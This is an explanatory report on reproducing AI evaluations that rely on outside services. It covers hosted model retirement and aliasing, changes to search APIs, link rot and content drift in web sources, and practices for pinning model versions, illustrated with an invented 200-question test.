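# Reproducibility of AI evaluations that depend on live external services

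## What it takes to repeat an evaluation that calls outside services

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it a set of tasks and grading its output. Developers, researchers and governments use evaluations to compare models and judge what a model can do. Many evaluations no longer run on a single machine. The model may run in one company's data centre, the facts it needs may be on live web pages, and another company's model may do the grading. If one of these services closes or changes, anyone who repeats the evaluation gets an error, or a different score for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested.

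### The parts, and whose computers they run on

Every evaluation has a model under test and a set of tasks, each with a criterion for success. A program called the harness gives the model its tasks and collects its answers. The harness may also supply tools, such as a search engine. A model that uses tools over many steps to reach a goal is called an agent. A scorer grades each answer, and it can be a fixed rule, a classifier service or a judge model, which is a language model that grades another model's answers. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the harness and the model together.

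Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, distinguishes what evaluators control from what they don't. Evaluators control the prompts, harness and scoring rules. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, changing the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11% and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15%. Evaluators can keep the harness code, but they don't control access to the model. When Epoch AI sent the same 198 science questions to the same models through different companies' servers, every model's score varied between companies. Some companies cut answers short or set lower length limits than they advertised. With one company, the setting for how hard the model should reason never reached it, so all three levels scored alike.

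In an invented example, a team writes 200 research questions, each of which needs facts from two live web pages. An agent answers them using a hosted model, which runs on a provider's computers and which users reach only by sending requests. The team calls the model by an alias, a name that the provider may point to a newer version at any time. The agent finds pages with a commercial search service, and a judge model compares each answer with a reference answer. The agent gets 124 of the 200 questions right, or 62%. Six months later, somebody else runs the team's code and gets 55%.

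### What "reproduced" and "replicated" mean

Computing researchers usually take their definitions of "reproduced" and "replicated" from the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that awards badges to papers whose results other people have confirmed. Under ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020), a result is reproduced when a different team obtains the measurement, to a stated precision, with the same procedure and measuring system under the same operating conditions. In computational work, this means that an independent group gets the same result using the original team's code, data and other artifacts. A result is replicated when a different team obtains it with a different measuring system, using artifacts that it developed completely independently. ACM used the two words the other way round until May 2020, when it swapped them to match other sciences,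 so a "replicated" badge from 2019 means what "reproduced" means now.

The person who got 55% has attempted neither a replication nor a reproduction. They used the team's own questions, prompts and code, so it was not a replication. But the alias may now lead to a different model and the search service may rank pages differently, so they did not have the same measuring system, which a reproduction requires. Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025), in *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance*, met this problem when they repeated software engineering studies that had used OpenAI's models. Their work fitted neither definition, so they used the two words interchangeably.

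ACM's wording also assumes that a team can tell whether it has the same measuring system, which it usually can't with a hosted model. In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) queried models by name at a commercial endpoint (the network address and model name to which requests go) and could not verify which model parameters produced the responses.

The drop to 55% could come from a change in the model being tested or in the test itself, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. If the provider pointed the alias at a new model, 55% may be correct for that model, and the right response is to report it as a new result. If the judge model became stricter, the agent is as good as it was, but the grading has changed and the test needs repair.

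Some of this confusion predates language models. Gundersen (2020), in *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility*, surveyed more than a dozen definitions and found that they conflict. Under one, "reproducibility requires changes", while under others everything must stay fixed. To resolve this, Gundersen asks which result people want to reproduce: the outcome (what the experiment produced), the analysis (the statistics computed from it) or the interpretation (the conclusion drawn).

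### Three aims that need different materials

In the invented test, the outcomes are the 200 answers, the analysis is the 62% figure, and the interpretation is the team's conclusion, for example that the agent does better with search than without it. Someone repeating the test could be trying to reproduce any of these three.

One goal is to obtain the same number again by putting all 200 questions to the agent a second time and scoring 62%. This depends the most on outside services, since the model, the search service, the pages and the judge must all behave as they did before. Even then, the match will rarely be exact. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a network of government evaluators in nine countries and the European Union, warns that outputs vary even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness, because of factors such as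 how a provider batches requests. Sarkar measured the effect on one task by repeatedly sending eight models identical requests to extract the structure of a prompt. The average overlap between the extracted sets ranged from 0.39 for the least consistent model to 0.96 for the most consistent, where 1 means identical sets. "The same number" therefore only makes sense within a tolerance, which is presumably why ACM's definitions mention a stated precision.

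A much easier aim is to check the original score using stored answers. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research proposals written by language models, archives every raw response from the hosted models, and its analysis scripts read only from that archive, so anyone can rerun the calculations after the models are gone. Recalculating the score from stored grades needs no outside service, but rescoring, which means grading the stored answers again, does need one if the scorer is a hosted judge. *LongSearchEval* (2026), a test of long web searches, distinguishes the two in its instructions and adds that rerunning its evaluator may give different output because providers revise their models.

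Recalculating results from stored outputs can change a study's findings. Sarkar reanalyzed 293 saved raw outputs without sending any new requests to the models. Some models had processed the same prompt in more than one round of measurement. Switching between two equally defensible rules for merging the rounds changed the figures for four of the eight models and moved the study's headline number by 7.1 percentage points. Stored answers can't show how a model would have answered on another try, or anything the harness failed to save.

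The remaining aim is to confirm the conclusion with new components. A second team might use another search service, current web pages and a different judge, and test whether search still helps. Agreement would be stronger evidence than a matching 62%, because it wouldn't depend on one company's ranking formula. Disagreement would be hard to interpret because everything changed at once, so it helps if the two tests share some components. Sarkar ran a second campaign on a different kind of prompt, but half of the original models were gone by then and only four appeared in both. The two rankings were similar (a rank correlation of 0.80), but four models are too few for this to prove anything.

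Which aim is worth the effort depends on the claim. Complete records are enough to check a claim about a past result, such as "This model scored 62% in March", but they can't establish a general claim such as "Search improves research agents".

### Four ways a dependency fails

The owner of an outside service can withdraw it. Sarkar took measurements between May 30 and June 11, 2026, and by August 17 ten of the study's fifteen models were no longer available at the endpoint, including four of the eight in its main table. Microsoft set August 11, 2025 as the end of its Bing Search APIs and pointed customers to a product that feeds web data to an AI agent while it writes its response, rather than returning search results to any program. According to Google's *Custom Search JSON API* documentation, that API will be available until January 1, 2027, but it is already closed to new customers, so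 a newcomer can't use it to repeat an older test. The replacement described in Google's *Evolving Programmable Search Engine* notice covers up to 50 web domains, and anyone who needs to search the whole web must register interest in another product. Scoring services can close too, as the toxicity-scoring service Perspective API did.

A service can also stay up but change its behaviour without users being told. NAAIMES lists several causes on the provider's side, including lower numerical precision and faulty configuration, and says that aggregate results may not reveal them. Sarkar concedes that a silent revision would have looked like ordinary variation between runs. Users of search services often have no version to track. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) describes a benchmark that sends every query through Tavily, a commercial search service that does not disclose its index, ranking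 model or freshness rules. *DR Tulu* (2025), a project on training research agents, includes a small experiment in which the researchers sent 100 queries to Google twice, about a week apart. The results diverged more than those of two nearly simultaneous calls.

*When Search Agents Should Ask* uses questions about stable facts, so a change in search results should affect how many searches an agent needs but not whether it can find the right answer, provided it can search without limit. If searches are capped, an agent that now needs more of them may run out and answer incorrectly.

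The web's version of this problem is content drift, where a page's address still works but its content has changed. *WebFovea* (2026), a study of an agent that operates websites by sight, reports that in 13 of 100 public tasks on live sites, the reference answer no longer matched the site, either because someone had updated the data or because the answer and the site defined the quantity differently. On these tasks, an agent that reads the page correctly is marked wrong.

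The last kind of failure is blocked access, where a person with a browser can read the page but the site refuses the agent. In *WebFovea* this affected 16 of the 100 tasks, more than drift did. *Back to Basics* (2026), another web agent study, cut the WebVoyager benchmark from 643 tasks to 536 by removing outdated tasks and tasks that no agent could complete from the study's network. It states that its scores are therefore not comparable with scores on the full set. It also reports that bot checks became more frequent as requests from one address increased, so an evaluation's own traffic can cause sites to block it.

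Withdrawal is usually easy to detect because providers publish dates, and the endpoint in Sarkar's study returned an error code with the retirement date attached. Silent change and content drift are not visible to the harness, which still receives a normal response. When access is blocked, the agent sees a CAPTCHA or a refusal, but the final score may not show it. *Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) compares published results on the WebVoyager tasks, including a score of 73.2% for one agent, whose evaluators counted blocked pages as failures, and 87% for another, whose evaluators had removed an unknown number of tasks. Because the evaluators treated tasks differently, it is impossible to tell how much of the gap is due to the agents.

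An evaluator's own software can also make a working service look unavailable. An earlier version of Sarkar's study reported that models from DeepSeek and Zhipu were inaccessible. The more likely cause was Sarkar's own program, which stopped waiting after 60 seconds and logged any slower reply as a failed connection. Sarkar withdrew the finding, but the provider had retired the models by then, and the cause remains unresolved.

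### An inventory for the invented test

The first step is to list every component, who owns it and what could substitute for it. The list for the 200-question test follows.

| Component | Owner | Version information available | How it can fail | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 questions and reference answers | The team | The team's own version number and date | Reference answers go out of date as pages drift | A corrected set under a new version number |
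| Harness | The team | Identifier of the exact code version | Stops working when a provider changes its interface | The stored code, adapted to the new interface |
| Model under test, through an alias | Model provider | The alias; sometimes a dated name in the response | Silent change when the alias moves; retirement | A dated version, for as long as the provider serves it |
| Search service | Search company | Interface version; nothing about index or ranking | Silent change; withdrawal; closure to new customers | Stored search responses; another search service |
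| 400 live web pages | Many site owners | Date of retrieval only | Pages vanish, drift or block the agent | Stored copies from a stated date |
| Judge model | Model provider, perhaps the same one | Model name; the team's own grading prompt | Silent change; retirement | A judge the team can download and keep; a fixed rule for short answers |

Stored search responses are a good replacement for live search if the queries repeat exactly. *SciHazard* (2026), a benchmark of scientific safety risks, uses live search during grading and saves each response under a key made from the query, the search settings and a date limit. A later run checks this store first and calls the live service only when it finds no match, so regrading with the same queries doesn't depend on the live service. But an agent in the invented test writes its own queries, and if it words one differently on the second run, the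 store has no matching response.

Using an open-weight model (one with downloadable parameters) as the judge solves the problem of withdrawal but reduces coverage. *Do learned image captioning metrics generalize?* (2026) leaves out judges that call a proprietary model, mainly because nobody can later reproduce a number from a model that its provider has updated or withdrawn. A repeatable comparison with the proprietary judges therefore has yet to be done.

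The model under test is hard to replace. If the claim is about that particular model, testing a substitute answers a different question. Open weights only partly solve this problem. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models that disappeared from Sarkar's endpoint, has downloadable parameters, so a reviewer with the hardware could still run it, but on a different system and with settings that may not match the provider's.

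The owner column shows which components can fail together. Sarkar's ten models became unavailable on two dates, three on June 16 and seven on July 15, because one company served them all. If a single provider hosts both the agent's model and the judge in the invented test, one retirement date can remove both. After that, nobody can run the old judge and a new one on the same answers to measure how far their grades differ.

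## Estimating how fast web sources decay

The hypothetical test depends on 400 live web pages, two per question, so the team needs to know how many questions will still have a correct source in a year or two. Most of the evidence on how fast web pages decay comes from research on citations. Footnotes with web addresses, like the test questions, rely on pages that somebody else controls, and researchers have been counting broken links in footnotes for more than twenty years.

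Link rot means that a web address no longer returns a page, and reference rot includes both link rot and content drift.

### Links that stop working

Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2014), in *Scholarly Context Not Found*, gathered more than 3.5 million articles published from 1997 to 2012 and extracted just over a million references to ordinary web pages, such as project sites and blogs. They left out references to journal articles, which have permanent identifiers and their own archives. A program requested each page on the live web and retried the failures two weeks later. It also searched six web archives for the copy closest in date to the citing article's publication. Klein and colleagues accepted a copy as a fair record of what the citing author had seen only if an archive had made it within 14 days of the article's publication. About 75% of the references had no such copy.

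An article counted as "infected" if even one of its references was dead or lacked a timely copy. About one in five science, technology and medicine articles was infected, compared with seven in ten of those that cited ordinary web pages. The one-in-five figure is extrapolated from one publisher's articles, and it is lower because most articles cited no ordinary web pages. Neither figure measures the chance that a page has disappeared, because nearly every infected article had a reference without a timely copy, and a page with no copy may still be online and unchanged.

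Dead links alone were less common. *Reference rot in web-based scholarly communication and link decoration* (Klein and Van de Sompel, 2015) reports link rot rates of 13% to 22% for articles from 2012, depending on the collection, and 18% to 41% for articles from 2005.

The Pew Research Center study *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024) is more useful for estimating loss by age. The researchers sampled about 91,000 pages from a web crawl for each year from 2013 to 2023. When they tried to open all the pages in autumn 2023, a quarter were gone. The last column of the table below, calculated from their results, shows the constant yearly rate of loss that would produce the same total.

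| Year of crawl | Approximate age when checked | Pages gone | Equivalent yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6 months | 8% | 15% |
| 2022 | 1.5 years | 15% | 10% |
| 2021 | 2.5 years | 22% | 9% |
| 2018 | 5.5 years | 31% | 7% |
| 2013 | 10.5 years | 38% | 4% |

Loss seems to be fastest in the first year or two, though a single check can't rule out that newer pages are less durable than older ones were. Chapekis and colleagues counted a page as gone only if its domain had disappeared or its server returned one of nine error codes. They didn't look at what the surviving pages said, so their figures are low estimates of reference rot.

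Bowers, Stanton and Zittrain found that links in New York Times articles also decay with age (*What the ephemerality of the Web means for your hyperlinks*, Columbia Journalism Review). Of 2.28 million links to other sites, they tested the 72% that led to a specific page rather than a home page. Of these, 6% of the links from 2018 were dead, compared with 43% from 2008 and 72% from 1998.

Home pages last much longer than the pages beneath them. Garg, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, sampled 27.3 million addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved pages, and found that only 35% still worked in 2023. Among the dead pages whose lifespan they could estimate, home pages had lasted a median of 8.8 years and deeper pages 1.3 years. These medians exclude pages that were still alive, so they understate how long a typical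 page lasts. The gap still matters when writing test questions, because specific facts are usually on deeper pages.

Results also depend heavily on the sample. Garg and colleagues point out that the search marketing company Ahrefs found 66% of links from 2013 dead, against Pew's 38% for pages from that year. The newest figure comes from 0.mk's *Where did the old web go?* (2026), which reports that 77% of 655,178 links from 2009 to 2014 failed to load in August 2026. 0.mk is a link-shortening company whose users were mostly in Macedonia, and some of the failures may be sites that refused its crawler. Its figure is therefore a poor guide to the pages a research test would use.

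### Pages that change

Measuring content drift is harder because researchers need to know what a page said when somebody cited it. In *Scholarly Context Adrift*, Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues (2016) inferred this for some of the same million references. For each reference, they searched 19 web archives for the last copy made before the citing article's publication and the first copy made after it. If the two copies got the maximum score on four measures of text similarity, the page had presumably not changed in between, and either copy could represent what the author saw. About 30% of the references passed this test. In August 2015, they fetched the live versions of those pages and compared them with the archived copies.

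About a fifth of the pages returned nothing. Of the 241,091 pages whose text the researchers could compare, 76% had changed. Even for articles from 2012, only about a quarter of the cited pages were unchanged three years later. Of the full million references, 18% had neither a live page nor a verified copy.

The 76% figure is probably too high for estimating how many test questions would break, because it counts any detectable change in the text. If a page counts as stable when its average similarity score is above 80 out of 100, 60% to 70% of the pages cited in 2012 were stable. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a page that changes every week will rarely have two identical copies, so the most changeable pages mostly dropped out before the comparison. Text similarity also doesn't show whether a particular fact survived, since changing one number can ruin a test question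 while leaving the page's score close to 100.

A human reviewer can check directly whether a page still contains the cited fact. For the CJR study, reviewers opened 4,500 links that still worked and judged whether each page had the information the article referred to. They found 13% had drifted, ranging from 4% for 2019 articles to 25% for 2009 articles. One link in a 2008 story about a member of the New York City Council now leads to the page of whoever represents that district.

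Zittrain, Albert and Lessig also used human reviewers in a 2014 study of legal citations, and found much more decay. According to The Practice's *Pausing the Internet* (2019), more than 70% of the web addresses in their sample of law journals and 50% of those in US Supreme Court opinions no longer produced the information cited. These figures combine link rot and drift, and some of the citations were more than 15 years old.

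### How many of the 200 questions survive

Suppose each page in the invented test has a 6% chance per year of ceasing to support its answer, through either link rot or drift. Its chance of lasting t years is then 0.94ᵗ. A question needs both of its pages, so the expected share of questions still intact is

0.94ᵗ × 0.94ᵗ = 0.94²ᵗ

That gives 88% after one year and 78% after two, or about 156 of the 200 questions. At a decay rate of 3% a year, 177 questions would survive two years, but at 10% only 131 would.

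A loss of 6% of pages a year is plausible over a decade or so. In the CJR study, 57% of links from 2008 still worked, and 75% of the working links from 2009 still showed the right information. Multiplying the two suggests that about 43% of links of that age were intact, a loss of about 7% a year over roughly 12 years. A 6% loss per page also makes 12% of questions fail in the first year, which matches the yearly rate at which sampled tasks from Mind2Web, a benchmark for web agents, expired.

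A 6% rate may be too low for the first few years, though. About 22% of Pew's pages from 2021 were gone after roughly two and a half years, not counting drift. At that rate, 122 of the 200 questions would still have both pages, rather than the 147 the formula predicts. Jones and colleagues cite a study of the UK web archive in which about 60% of pages were gone or unrecognizable after two years. If the team's pages decayed that fast, it would have about 32 questions left.

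This uncertainty makes it hard to explain the agent's fall from 62% to 55% in six months. The formula predicts that 12 questions would break in that time. If those 12 are as hard as the rest and the agent now fails them all, its score falls to 58%, which leaves three points unexplained. But 8% of the newest pages in Pew's sample had disappeared within about six months. At that rate, 31 questions would break and the score would fall to 52%, so page decay could explain the whole drop. The damage might also be smaller than either estimate, since an agent with live search may find the same fact on another page. Finding out would require someone to check the 400 pages.

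The formula assumes that the two pages behind a question fail independently. If both are on the same site, they may disappear together. If they always did, the second page would add no risk, and 177 questions would survive two years instead of 156.

Different questions can also rely on the same site. This doesn't change the expected number of survivors, but it makes the actual number much less predictable. If every page failed independently, the number of survivors after two years would usually be within 12 of the expected 156. But if 40 questions rely on one government site, a reorganization of that site can break all 40 on the same day.

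Pages often fail together. In Pew's sample, 25% of pages were missing, and 9% of the sample was missing because the whole domain had stopped working. In 0.mk's crawl, 98,778 of the 133,605 hosts had no working page. The CJR study found higher rates of rot in links to specific pages on government and education sites. It gives the example of whitehouse.gov, which keeps its address but changes its content and structure with each administration.

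The formula also assigns every page the same risk, but a team can improve on that estimate by looking at each page's history. Klein and colleagues cite research by Ntoulas and others showing that a page's past rate of change reliably predicts its future rate. Someone choosing between two sources for a question can therefore compare archived copies of each and pick the one that has changed less. Spreading the questions over many sites reduces the risk of losing many at once.

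### Saving a page at the moment of citation

Public archives save many pages that later disappear, but far from all. For *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026), the Internet Archive checked 5.4 million addresses from the Pew study against the Wayback Machine. About 26% were dead. The Wayback Machine had copies of most of these, leaving 10% of all the addresses with neither a live page nor a copy there. Another 18% still worked but had no copy, so they would be lost if their owners removed them. The results for recent years overstate the Wayback Machine's coverage, because it had imported data from the same crawls that Pew sampled. The Internet Archive also relied on status codes and didn't check whether the pages had the right content.

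A copy that an archive happens to make may also date from long before or after the citation. Researchers therefore recommend saving the page when citing it. WebCite was an early service for this, but few authors used it. Klein and colleagues suspect that authors either didn't know about reference rot or didn't want to take an extra step. Perma.cc, a project of the Harvard Law School Library, offers a similar service. An author submits an address, and Perma.cc saves the page and returns a permanent link to the copy. To avoid relying on authors to remember, Klein and colleagues experimented with automatic tools, including one that archives each page when an author bookmarks it. The team behind the invented test could similarly have a program save both pages whenever someone adds a question.

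Replacing the original address with a link to the saved copy creates a new problem, because archives can close too. The arts organization Rhizome said in its *Announcement to Conifer Users* (2025) that it would discontinue its web archiving service in June 2026, although it promised to keep existing collections accessible. If an archive and its copies disappear, a reader who has only the archive's link can't look for the page elsewhere.

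Klein and colleagues propose keeping the original address in the link and adding the address of the archived copy and the date of the citation. A reader can then see the current page or the saved one. If the archive has closed, the reader can use the original address and the date to search other archives for a copy from around the same time.

The Memento protocol automates that search. A program sends an archive a web address and a date, and the archive returns its copy closest to that date. An aggregator can send the same request to many archives and choose the best match. The Memento Project says that most public web archives support the protocol. According to Wikipedia, Los Alamos National Laboratory closed the project in September 2025 because of budget constraints. Individual archives can still support the protocol, but the project's own aggregator may no longer be available.

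Archives are also losing access to news sites. Lozo (2026) reported in April that 241 sites, including the New York Times and USA Today, were refusing the Internet Archive's crawler. The publishers want to stop AI companies from training models on archived articles. In June, Techdirt cited a Nieman Lab count of more than 340 local US news sites that were limiting the archive's access. A team that writes questions about current events will often cite such sites, so it needs to save its own copies.

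### Where the comparison with citations fails

The comparison holds well for web pages. Site owners seldom have a reason to keep a page unchanged for a footnote or a test question, and in both cases a saved copy can replace the original. If a page from the invented test disappears, a reviewer can read the team's copy and confirm that the reference answer was correct when it was written.

Anyone who can open a web page can usually copy the text that a question depends on, but users of a hosted model can save only its answers to the requests they send. After the provider retires the model, they can't get answers to new requests. Outside archives can't help, because they had the same limited access.

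The decay formula doesn't suit hosted models either. Web pages tend to fail a few at a time, and if 44 of a test's 200 questions break, the team can still use the test by removing them and recalculating the old score on the other 156. But once a provider retires the model being tested, nobody can run any of the questions on it again.

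## Pinning the model version and planning for its retirement

A team testing a hosted model can't stop the provider from withdrawing it, but the team can find out exactly which model it is testing, record enough for someone else to request the same one, and finish the work that needs the model while it is still available. Deprecation is the provider's announcement that it will withdraw a model, and retirement is the withdrawal itself. The model normally keeps working between the two.

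### How to pin a version

A pinned version is a dated model name that the provider says will keep referring to the same model. The team in the invented test used an alias, so it first needs to find the dated name behind it. Providers publish these names in their documentation. OpenAI, for example, lists GPT-5 both as `gpt-5` and as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The alias `chat-latest` would be a particularly bad choice for an evaluation. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, it follows whichever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI updated it in June 2026 and again in August.

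Model names that include a date are becoming less common. Anthropic offered Claude Opus 4.5 as `claude-opus-4-5-20251101`, but newer names such as `claude-opus-5-5` have no date, and neither do Google's main Gemini names. If a name has no date, the team has to check the provider's documentation to see whether it always refers to the same version, and should record when it checked.

The harness should then send the full name with every request, including requests to the judge model and to any model that summarizes pages for the agent. Some harnesses switch to a backup model when a request fails. The team should turn this off, because a few dozen answers from another model could shift the score without anyone noticing.

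Most services return a model name with each answer, and the harness should store that too. If the team used an alias, the returned name may show which version the alias pointed to. If the returned name differs from the requested one, the team should find out why before using the results.

The team also needs to record the date, host, region and settings. The host matters because the same model can respond differently through different interfaces. APIYI, a company that resells access to models, reports an example in its notice *Google has published the official gemini-3.8-flash spec sheet* (2026). When APIYI requested "minimal" reasoning from Gemini 3.8 Flash, Google's own interface returned an error. Google's interface for requests in OpenAI's format ignored the setting, and the model reasoned as usual. A harness using the second interface would have logged a setting that never took effect.

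Model availability varies by region. Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on September 2, 2026, but according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*, it didn't reach the Canadian and Japanese regions until November 9. Default settings also change between models, so teams need to record even the settings they leave alone, and the safest record is the complete request.

A company can also retire the same model from its app and its API (the interface that programs use) at different times. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026 but plans to keep it in the API until January 2027 (OpenAI, 2026). A study that used the API should therefore have access to its model for eleven months longer than one that used the ChatGPT website.

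The team should keep its prompts and grading instructions in its own files. OpenAI let customers store prompts on its platform and run evaluations there, but in June 2026 it announced that both services would shut down on November 30.

### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google promise

The three companies offer quite different terms. Google also sells Gemini through two services with separate rules, a developer API and Google Cloud.

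| Service | Minimum notice | What happens to requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models; 3 months for specialized variants; possibly 2 weeks for previews | They fail |
| Anthropic | 60 days for publicly released models | They fail |
| Google's developer API | 2 weeks for previews, and before a "latest" alias moves | Some fail; others go to a newer model |
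| Google Cloud | Sets a date after releasing the next stable version; blocks new users a month before that date | They usually fail |

OpenAI's six-month notice period is the longest, but OpenAI hasn't always kept to it. It gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5 but only three for the remaining versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, announcing on October 14, 2026 that they would shut down on January 14, 2027. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons, but it doesn't give a reason in this case.

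The published shutdown dates can also be contradictory. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed the GPT-4 version `gpt-4-1106-preview` as both shut down in March and due to shut down in October. Sending a test request is a more reliable way to check whether a model is still available than reading the list. OpenAI's API can also return a model's shutdown date, so a harness can look it up before each run.

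Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives less notice but sets an earliest possible retirement date for each active model, about a year after release. In early 2026, Anthropic gave earliest dates for eight active models, and it has not retired any of them early. It retired Claude Opus 4.1 on the first permitted day and Claude Sonnet 4.5 two months after its earliest date. The notice period has shrunk from about six months for Claude Opus 3 in 2025 to between 60 and 62 days for every retirement announced in 2026.

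Anthropic's retirement dates apply only to platforms that Anthropic runs. Amazon sets its own dates for Bedrock, and Google does the same for the version of Claude it manages, so a model can be retired on one platform and still be available on another.

Google makes the weakest promise about model names. It says a stable name points to a specific model and that stable models "usually don't change". In July 2026, its example of a stable name was `gemini-3.5-flash`. On October 8, Google deprecated that model and began redirecting all requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. The same day, it began redirecting requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, released eight weeks earlier, to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

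This has since happened to more models. According to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash since December 1. Requests for Gemini 4 Argon, which came out in October, will go to Gemini 4 Carbon from December 15.

These redirects keep apps working, but they are bad for evaluations because the harness runs normally and may record the new model's score under the old model's name. The same name may also refer to different models on Google's two services. On November 16, Google Cloud still listed Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.7 Flash as supported, more than a month after the developer API had started redirecting both.

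A provider can close a model to new users while existing users keep access. In September 2026, Google restricted its Gemini 2.5 models to people who had already used them, but said the models were not deprecated. An independent reviewer with a new account could no longer repeat a Gemini 2.5 evaluation, even though the original team still could.

### How retirement affects published research

An early dispute over retirement concerned Codex, a family of OpenAI models that wrote code. In March 2023, OpenAI emailed users that it would shut off Codex on March 23, about three days later. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that around a hundred papers had used Codex and that nobody would be able to reproduce the results of those papers. OpenAI partly reversed the decision by keeping Codex available through its researcher access program, so researchers had to apply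 before they could repeat the experiments.

Notice periods are much longer now, but they are still short compared with the time it takes to publish research and have others check it. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) measured the gap in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, using 61,077 abstracts from 2022 through March 2026 in PubMed, a database of biomedical research. A language model extracted the names of the models each study used, and human reviewers found it 96.2% accurate on a sample of 50 abstracts. The researchers then looked up the retirement dates of the 50 most common models. This gave them 8,931 mentions of models in 5,242 papers, counting each model in a paper as a separate mention.

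Commercial closed models accounted for 77.7% of the mentions, and open-weight models for 12.2%. The rest were products such as Microsoft Copilot, which have no public version history. OpenAI's models made up almost two-thirds of the total, so its retirement schedule affects much of the field.

In 42% of the mentions, the provider had retired the model before the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years of publication. Only 2.9% of the mentions were of models already retired at publication. Among models with a known retirement date, the median time from publication to retirement was 538 days, or about a year and a half. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 in October 2025, and a third of the 172 papers that named it came out after that.

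The 42% figure is probably too low now. When Wolfrath and colleagues gathered their dates, OpenAI had not announced a retirement date for GPT-4o (1,318 mentions) or GPT-4o mini (124 papers). OpenAI is now due to retire both in January 2027. If all of those mentions came within two years of that date, the total would rise to about 58%, but the true figure will be somewhat lower because some of the papers came out in 2024.

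The study also used only abstracts, so it doesn't show which version a paper used when its abstract gives only "GPT-4". The version matters because OpenAI retired one GPT-4 version in March 2026 and scheduled another for retirement in October. The study measures only whether researchers can still call the model, not whether they can check a score from stored answers. It now has the same problem it describes, because it extracted the model names with `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, which OpenAI will retire in January. However, it used the model through Microsoft's service, which may retire it on a different date.

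The largest group of retirements in the study was due on October 23, 2026, when OpenAI planned to shut down the main versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, along with o1 and several others. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo together made up 42% of all mentions. By November 18, OpenAI had removed these models from its list of upcoming shutdowns, so the retirements appear to have gone ahead. GPT-5 was still listed for shutdown on December 11.

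For the invented test, the team should consider retirement dates when it first chooses a model. Suppose it begins in December 2026 and expects to publish in June 2027. Anthropic may retire Claude Opus 4.6 as early as February 5, before the paper appears. It has promised not to retire Claude Opus 5.5 before September 22, which would leave other researchers at least three months to repeat the test. That is still a short time, so the team would do better to ask a second group to run the test before publication. The second group should start using the model early, in case the provider closes it to new users.

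Before the model is retired, the team should also run the 200 questions several times to measure how much the score varies, and keep all the answers. In October 2026, someone on OpenAI's developer forum asked whether anyone had kept outputs and benchmark data from an old GPT-3.5 Turbo version, and got no replies.

When the provider announces a retirement date, the team can do a bridging run, in which it gives the old and new models the same questions and compares the results. OpenAI gives customers similar advice about changing models. The replacement needs a pinned name too, because a provider's recommendation can change within months. In August, OpenAI recommended GPT-5.6 Sol as the successor to GPT-5, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol.

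### What a pinned version doesn't fix

A pinned name identifies, at best, a particular set of model parameters. The model's answers also depend on the provider's surrounding software and rules, which can change while the name stays the same.

Providers announce some of these changes. In March 2026, OpenAI fixed a bug in the component that processes images for GPT-5.4 and told users that some image tasks might improve. Anyone who tested GPT-5.4 on images before and after the fix may have got different scores under the same model name. A month earlier, OpenAI changed the software that runs GPT-5.2, making it about 40% faster. It said that the model's parameters were unchanged, but unchanged parameters don't guarantee identical answers. Faster software may do calculations in a different order or with fewer digits. A small rounding difference can change one word, and the rest of the answer may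 then diverge.

A provider can also add hidden instructions ahead of the user's prompt or use safety filters to block requests and answers. If a filter becomes stricter, a question the model used to answer may now produce a refusal. A harness that marks refusals as wrong answers would record this as a loss of ability, so harnesses should count refusals separately. Wolfrath and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't capture such changes, so some models they treat as available may no longer behave as they did when the papers were written.

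Providers can also remove settings. Anthropic removed three settings that control how the model samples words, including temperature, from the October 21, 2026 version of its API. A harness that sends any of them to that version gets an error. Earlier API versions also reject non-default values of these settings for recent Claude models. Google deprecated the same three settings in July. An old harness may therefore need editing before it can test a new model, and the new run can't match the old sampling conditions.

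Some services have offered a seed, a number meant to make random choices repeatable. OpenAI described its seed setting as best-effort and didn't guarantee identical answers. On services without a seed setting, the practical alternative is to run each question several times and report the average and the spread.

Open-weight models avoid some of these problems only if the team runs them itself. Each company that hosts a model chooses its own software and numerical precision, and Epoch AI's scores varied between hosts, so a name such as "DeepSeek V3" isn't enough to identify what a study used. If an intermediary forwards requests to whichever host is cheapest, one run can even mix answers from several hosts. A team that must use an intermediary should pin the host as well as the model.

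### Choosing a hosted model, an open-weight model or both

If the team's claim is about a hosted model, it has to test that model. Hosted models also require no specialized hardware, and Wolfrath and colleagues accept that the models' performance and convenient tools make them an understandable choice. However, the provider decides when to retire the model, and the evaluation can't be rerun after that.

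With an open-weight model, the team can keep the exact files. Other researchers can run those files years later, choose their own temperature and seed, and check that nobody has altered the model. Wolfrath and colleagues recommend open-weight models for work that must stay repeatable for a long time, such as support for clinical guidelines or submissions to regulators, and they want authors to archive the parameters with the paper. They cite studies in which open-weight models were competitive with closed ones on particular medical tasks, including summarizing evidence and extracting information from radiology reports.

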